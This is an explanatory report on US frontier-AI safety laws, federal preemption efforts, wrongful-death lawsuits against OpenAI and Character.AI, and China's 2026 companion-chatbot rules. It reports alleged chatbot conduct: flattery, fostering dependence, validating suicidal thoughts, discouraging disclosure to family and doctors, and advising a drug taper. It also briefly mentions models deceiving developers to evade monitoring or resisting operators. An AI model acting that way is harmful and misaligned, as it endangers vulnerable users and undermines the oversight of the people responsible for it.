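Companies must report only four kinds of serious incident. The first three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose agent broke into a stranger's network and stole data would probably not have to report it if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the agent had not deceived its developer in that way.

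California, New York and Illinois all exempted incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public would not see them. State officials will instead produce yearly summaries that omit names and combine the incidents. California's summaries are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing or managing these incidents. A company may not punish them for warning the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, employees can sue over retaliation. If they show that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without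 the warning. Illinois employees would have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, because SB 315 does not let individuals sue.

Illinois's audit requirement is the strongest check on whether companies follow their own plans. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial tie to it and show the auditor its unredacted documents. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, in which the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the product. The firm also notes that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify compliance.

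The mother in the earlier example could not use any of these statutes against the chatbot company. An injury to one teenager falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and only a state's attorney general can enforce the safety duties. New York and Illinois legislators wrote that their acts create no private right of action. She could still use the older judge-made claims and the separate state laws on companion chatbots.

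### How opposition shaped the laws

The template took shape after two governors rejected stricter versions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a public letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53 kept the focus on size but dropped most of SB 1047's controls.

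New York followed a similar course. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and she recorded her concerns in an approval memo. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely resembles California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

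By the time Illinois acted, the largest companies had stopped resisting this kind of law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, the Daily Herald reported. The companies may accept oversight, or they may see little added burden in a law built on documents they already publish. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, which favours the second explanation, although the Illinois audit adds a new burden.

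In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate under this pressure. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

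The industry also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such funds must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so voters could see who was paying. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, put the industry's contributions to political funds that year at hundreds of millions of dollars, though he leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that campaigns against preemption.

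### Washington's attempts to override the states

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up innovation, build AI infrastructure and have agencies remove rules that stood in the way, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). For safety, it called for CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for the Communist Party's talking points. The plan also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" laws.

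On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt to attach preemption to unrelated legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Butler replied that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. An executive order directs federal agencies, so the task force still had to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law.

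The test case concerned a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. The administration got much of what it wanted but did not establish that it could override a state AI law. Its equal-protection argument would also be of little use against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination.

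In May 2026 National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) found that two other parts of the order, the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws and the FTC's policy statement, had stalled. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November the statement was still a proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

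Only Congress could settle the question of preemption. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked it to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on children, fraud and consumer protection, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The line between development and use is hard to draw. Texas, a Republican state, forbids developing AI that encourages suicide, and the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said the plan could strike out parts of the Texas law and leave others, according to WTOP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

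In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In return, large developers would face an independent audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On paper those duties were tougher than any state's, but they too would expire after three years. A letter opposing the preemption was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

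The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the bill would move the three laws to the federal level.

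The midterm elections on 3 November changed the prospects for federal preemption. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the state laws remain in force until it passes federal legislation.

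### A voluntary accord, an inquiry and lawsuits

The administration has also asked companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. An Illinois audit will cover similar matters, and companies that skip it can face a penalty.

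The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation had been under way for weeks and that the New York Post had broken the story. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public learned of this one from the press. Because the FTC can demand internal documents, its probe could be more intrusive than the Accord. The FTC was also proposing to limit what states could demand.

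On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Three days later Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents that followed its tests of AI agents. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The allegations are untested, but they name the company and describe its alleged conduct, which SB 53's first yearly summary of incidents, due from January, will not do.

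### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the differing state rules threatened America's lead in the AI race. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trump made the same case when he signed the December order, saying there would be one winner, probably the United States or China, Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported.

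The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

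Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He added that such conflicts burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

That example concerns child safety online and doesn't apply well to frontier models. The three frontier laws share their definitions and most of their text, and the $500 million threshold exempts small companies from the main duties. A large developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit would meet the strictest version of both duties. All three states also allow a company to satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, if there ever is one. The costs could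 still grow, since New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and other states may pass modified versions of these laws.

The argument that state laws hold back American developers in competition with China is weaker still. State frontier laws mostly require disclosure, and they let companies redact trade secrets. None of the three states requires approval before a model's release, whereas the CAC reviews public chatbots before launch. Chinese developers do not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and competitors might learn something from American disclosures. But supporters of preemption have not shown that writing these documents has delayed an American model.

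Fiefia defends state laws as experiments Congress can learn from, and he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Both positions are compatible with a single national rule for frontier models, as long as Congress writes it before removing the state laws.

### Size and catastrophe, or a public launch

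American frontier laws and the Chinese filing system apply different tests to companies. California's tests are mainly how much computing power a company used and how much money it earned, while China's is whether the company offers the public a service that could influence opinion.

A ten-person start-up that launches a general chatbot in Shanghai must complete the filing or the lighter registration, but in San Francisco it would have no obligations under SB 53 unless it had trained its own frontier model. The Chinese review also covers content such as insults to national heroes, which the American frontier laws do not regulate.

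California is stricter than China when a large laboratory keeps a powerful model in-house. China requires no filing from the laboratory, even if the model resists its operators. California requires it to publish a plan for internal risks and send the state regular summaries of any assessments. But the laboratory need not report most misbehaviour during testing, because the legislature limited that duty to serious harm and dangerous kinds of deception.

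The California and Chinese triggers both leave gaps. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and they told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. The trigger used by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) covers small companies, but only at launch.

The White House briefly considered moving closer to the Chinese approach. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had raised fears about cyberattacks, officials discussed requiring government clearance before the release of certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, according to the National Law Review. The clearance would have covered national security dangers rather than political content.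 The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June made testing voluntary.

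## Lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths in the United States

Families whose relatives died after long conversations with chatbots have sued the companies that make them under state injury law. Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first wrongful-death suit of this kind against an AI company in October 2024. By December 2026, a judge in San Francisco was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, and at least ten states were also suing the company. No jury had reached a verdict in any of the families' cases, so their accounts of what the chatbots did were still allegations.

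Most of the families claim negligence and two kinds of product liability, design defect and failure to warn. Design defect makes a company liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if the company was careful. Failure to warn means the company did not tell users or parents about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Relatives of people who died also claim wrongful death, which lets them recover their own losses from a death caused by someone else's wrongdoing.

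### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had used Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or famous characters, and he had talked mostly to a bot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia, his mother, sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the bot had sexual conversations with her son, presented itself as a real person and deepened his attachment to it while he withdrew from his family and school. She included Google because the founders had worked on chatbots there before starting the company, and because Google rehired them in 2024 and paid to license the company's technology. Google replied that it had no part in designing or running the app.

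Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and the public's right to receive them, much as it had protected musicians and game publishers whom families blamed for suicides in the 1980s. The company did not rely on Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably because its own software writes the bots' messages.

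On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas in a conversation. She dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, and removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case, but kept Google as a defendant.

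The ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not find that the app had harmed anyone. Other judges can ignore her reasoning. But other families' lawyers could cite the ruling, and it allowed Garcia's lawyers to continue gathering evidence.

The case ended before a jury could hear that evidence. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023. The parties did not disclose the terms. Garcia's trial had been due in November 2026, and an appeal would probably have produced the first authoritative American ruling on whether a chatbot's words are protected speech.

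### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Lawyers from Tech Justice Law helped prepare the case and later wrote that they had built it "in large part" on what they had learned from working on Garcia.

The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). They also allege that it gave him specific instructions. They fault ChatGPT's design, arguing that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety, Fortune (2025) reported.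 The family's lawyers say OpenAI could easily have ended the conversations, since it already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed what it called his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI's terms required a parent's consent for users under 18 and barred users from getting around its safeguards.

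Both sides rely on the same chat logs. OpenAI counts the referrals to crisis help, while the family's lawyers count the 377 messages that they say OpenAI's own software flagged for self-harm. Both counts could be right, because a chatbot can repeat a hotline number and then continue a conversation about self-harm. A jury could treat the referrals either as a real safeguard or as a sign that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI's misuse defence looks weaker, because American product law generally expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager confiding in a chatbot is easy to foresee.

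The family will find it harder to prove causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which someone who wronged them earlier is not liable. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. This is one reason the lawyers stress dependence and delusion as much as any single answer from the chatbot.

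### From eight suits to 33

On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. They then asked the state courts to put all eight cases under one judge. OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and the bank representing another victim's estate opposed it, probably because coordination would slow their cases.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and included four newer cases, for a total of 12. His ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), also paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December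 Focal News, a San Francisco local news site, reported 33 coordinated suits in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

| Case | Filed | Who died | Stage by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Adam Raine, 16 | Coordinated, before trial |
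| Lacey v. OpenAI | November 2025 | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Coordinated, before trial |
| Shamblin v. OpenAI | November 2025 | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Coordinated, before trial |
| Fox v. OpenAI | November 2025 | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Coordinated, before trial |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | December 2025 | Suzanne Adams, killed by her son | Coordinated, before trial |
| Habib v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Mathias Habib, 15 | Coordinated, before trial |
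| Wan family v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Wan Bowen, 31 | No ruling yet |

The first eight suits all concern GPT-4o. The plaintiffs object to five features: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, prompts that kept the conversation going, and constant availability. Four of the families also claim "negligence per se", which means the company broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

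In a lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, who lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026, his father alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into bleak philosophical ideas, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he wrote about suicide. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, Mathias had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, so his conversations in the weeks before his death were probably with a later model. If so, OpenAI could not argue, as it has in another suit, that the version involved was old and no longer available.

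Wan Qun and Xu Meiqin, who live in China, brought the other suit over the death of their daughter, a software engineer in Seattle. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reported that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. The case does not involve suicide, and she had not turned to the chatbot for companionship.

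In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, had fed his adult son's delusions and encouraged his suicide. Google said that Gemini had identified itself as AI and referred the son to a crisis line many times. OpenAI offered much the same defence in Raine.

Other plaintiffs blame chatbots for violence against third parties. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and both estates have sued OpenAI. By April 2026 the company had failed to stop the suit by Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Families have also sued over mass shootings in Florida and Canada. In the Canadian cases, OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised. But the company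 denies that it owes the public a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's credible threats, according to Field (2026), *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. It made the same argument to a federal court in Florida in October, in the shooting cases, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If Schulman accepts the argument, the families will lose the claims that do not require proof of carelessness and will have to rely on negligence. The Hangzhou Internet Court also considered a Chinese chatbot a service rather than a product.

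The families reply that they are challenging decisions OpenAI made once for every user, as a car maker does when it chooses the brakes for a model. This argument is persuasive for features such as memory and flattery, but less so for a particular answer, which depends on what the user typed and may never appear again. Conway drew a similar line in Garcia, and other judges may find it attractive because it lets them avoid the hardest free-speech questions.

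State attorneys general have found a way around both problems by suing over deception. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with large identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI falsely told parents and the public its products were safe. A state that sues over deception has to show that the company's claims were misleading, but it generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

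The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix trace this claim to the states' strategy against Meta, which settled with the states in August. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed on 17 November with a $2 billion suit, as Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*.

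### What the suits changed

Lawsuits made these deaths public. Sewell Setzer had been dead for eight months, and Juliana Peralta for nearly two years, when the public learned about the chatbots from their families' complaints. The New York Times published long articles about Setzer and Raine, with excerpts from their chat logs, as their parents sued. Both cases also reached readers in China through the Fudan University report.

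It is harder to tell whether the suits also changed what companies and governments did, because another story broke the same month. On 14 August 2025, 12 days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported that a leaked internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry the next day. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children.

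On 11 September 2025, 16 days after the Raines sued, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about how they test their companion chatbots, limit children's use and earn money from engagement. The lawsuits may have helped to start the inquiry, but it also covered four companies that were not defendants in the death suits (Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI). The companies' answers are confidential unless the FTC chooses to publish its findings.

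The lawsuits influenced Congress more directly. On 16 September Hawley held a Senate hearing on chatbots. The parents who testified were all plaintiffs: Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who had sued Character.AI anonymously. Two bills followed within six weeks. The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would ban AI companions for minors. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let people sue over AI systems under federal law. It would also define those systems as products, which would settle OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service.

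OpenAI's response to Raine is the clearest case of a company reacting to a suit. On the day the Raines filed, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it planned to improve, and wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to share its plans sooner. Altman announced a system to estimate users' ages on the morning of the Senate hearing, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit was filed.

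The evidence is more mixed for Character.AI. The company announced new safety features when Garcia sued, but it did not stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its bots until November 2025, more than a year later. It announced the ban the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit probably contributed by attracting those reporters and regulators, but it was not enough on its own to bring about the ban.

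OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o probably did not begin as a concession to the families. The company had tried to retire the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored it after users protested. When it withdrew the model in February 2026, it said that very few people were still choosing it. The suits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep the model, but its own plans are enough to explain the decision.

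### State laws on companion chatbots

New York, California, Washington and Oregon have passed laws that require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

| State | Passed | In force | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | May 2025 | November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California (SB 243) | October 2025 | January 2026 | Injured individuals |
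| Washington | 2026 | January 2027 | Attorney general, and individuals under consumer protection law |
| Oregon | 2026 | January 2027 | Injured individuals |

New York's law came after Garcia's suit but before Raine's. It requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human.

SB 243 has the best-documented link to a lawsuit. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. He cited her son's death, and she campaigned with him for the bill. Under SB 243, a company must publish its plan for preventing content that encourages suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide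 Prevention.

SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The mother in the earlier example could sue under the statute if she lived in California and the chatbot company had broken one of these rules, but she would have to show that the violation injured her son. The families of Adam Raine and the others who died in 2025 cannot use the statute because it was not yet in force when they died.

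Garcia's suit helped put companion chatbots on the legislature's agenda in California, but even there public sympathy did not decide what the resulting law, SB 243, contained. Legislators and the governor negotiated its terms with industry, as they would for any other bill. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support after legislators weakened it. On the day Governor Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the stricter bill could amount to a complete ban for minors.

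In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow spoke to reporters but did not bring a widely reported lawsuit, and no comparable wave of American hearings or laws followed. The comparison with the American cases proves little, because the country was different and the technology was new to most people. But it suggests that a news story alone may fade, whereas a lawsuit gives reporters and legislators a named plaintiff, a published complaint and new events to follow for years.

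### Settled, unproven and overlooked cases

The January settlements ended discovery in the cases they covered, so the public may never see much of what Character.AI's staff knew about the risks to children. The San Francisco cases could reveal more, because the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records. But OpenAI can also settle, and it has the strongest reason to do so just before damaging documents would appear at trial.

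Even a verdict for the Raines would be weak evidence of how dangerous chatbots are in general, because a civil jury needs only to find it more likely than not that ChatGPT contributed to one boy's death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Some of them will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT does, and the chatbot may have helped others, who have no reason to sue. Only studies that compare similar people with and without chatbots could show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of deaths.

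The cases that drew the most attention are also not typical of the suits. The first eight OpenAI suits concerned five deaths, three of them of adults. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who brought the other three suits, are adults who survived what they describe as delusions brought on by ChatGPT. Yet the Senate hearing and the FTC orders focused on children, and SB 243 gives its strongest protections to minors. Wan Bowen's parents complain of medical advice, and a reminder to take a break would have done little to help in that case.

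Lawyers also influence which harms the public hears about. Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Edelson PC brought most of the best-known cases, and in late 2025 the first two said they were investigating dozens more. The growth from 12 suits to 33 therefore reflects how many clients lawyers could find and take on, as well as how many people were harmed.

A lawsuit can also make public an accusation that prosecutors lack the evidence to pursue. James Gates sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence, Hindustan Times reported.

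The Habib and Wan families, in Lebanon and China, could sue in San Francisco because OpenAI is based there. If a Chinese company had made the chatbot, they would probably have had to start with a Chinese court or regulator.

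## China's 2026 rules on AI companions

China's national rules on AI companions, the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic interaction services, took effect on 15 July 2026. Parents can cite them when they complain about a chatbot companion. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. On 10 April it issued the final text jointly with the state economic planner, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

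Almost no cases of injury from companion apps were public in China when the CAC wrote the draft. Chinese lawyers and scholars mostly discussed cases from American courts.

### American lawsuits as Chinese evidence

In February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) observed in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that China had seen no comparably publicised deaths. But people in Chinese policy circles often cited Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit against Character.AI. Singer and Sheehan say this attention led to the inclusion of emotional dependence in the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, and they see the draft rules as the next step.

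Chinese lawyers drew on the same material. Jia and Long (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote in a note on the draft that extreme incidents reported in the media had made the government act sooner. A Chinese-language compliance guide on Mondaq surveys cases, starting with the Character.AI suits, followed by an Italian fine on the companion app Replika and a South Korean fine on the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda, but includes no Chinese case. An earlier Fudan University report on companions had opened with the American suits, and Xin (2026), also at Fudan, compared the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御*.

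Garcia's suit settled before any court had decided the facts, so it was weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. Chinese officials also had their own reasons to act. They already limited the hours minors could spend on video games, and the 2023 rules on generative AI had called vaguely for measures against addiction. The CAC's public explanation was general, with an official citing harm to minors, weaker information security, threats to people's lives and health, and ethical problems, according to the Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026).

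Chinese surveys suggested heavy reliance on chatbots, but not injuries from them. In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed about 8,500 minors, and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. In a Tencent Research Institute survey, 56% chose AI to confide their worries in and 14.4% chose a person. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) reported both results.

American influence may extend to the details of the rules. California's companion law, SB 243, requires a break reminder for minors after three hours, and the Chinese draft required one after two. Singer and Sheehan suspect the similarity is deliberate, since Chinese policy specialists follow American legislation closely and adapt the parts they find useful.

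### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC does not publish the comments it receives, so the changes between the draft and the final rules are the best evidence of what commenters objected to. The table compares the Chinese draft, which Huanqiu republished in full, with City-Yuwa's translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
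| Services covered | Any that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users | Only those that offer continuing emotional interaction |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for any conversation data | Separate consent only for conversation data that is sensitive personal information |
| A user in clear danger of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
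| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other companion services under age 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of a user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Companies worried most about the draft's scope. Nearly every public chatbot imitates the way people talk and responds to feelings if a user raises them, so Singer and Sheehan thought the definition could cover almost all of them. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards at TC260, proposed a technical test. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if the system met two of three conditions: it recognised the user's emotions, changed its answers because of them, or used a structured empathetic style.

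The final text instead uses duration as the criterion. It adds the word "continuing" and exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools, provided that they do not offer continuing emotional interaction. The Mondaq guide warns that an office assistant that remembers an employee's moods from one session to the next could still fall under the rules.

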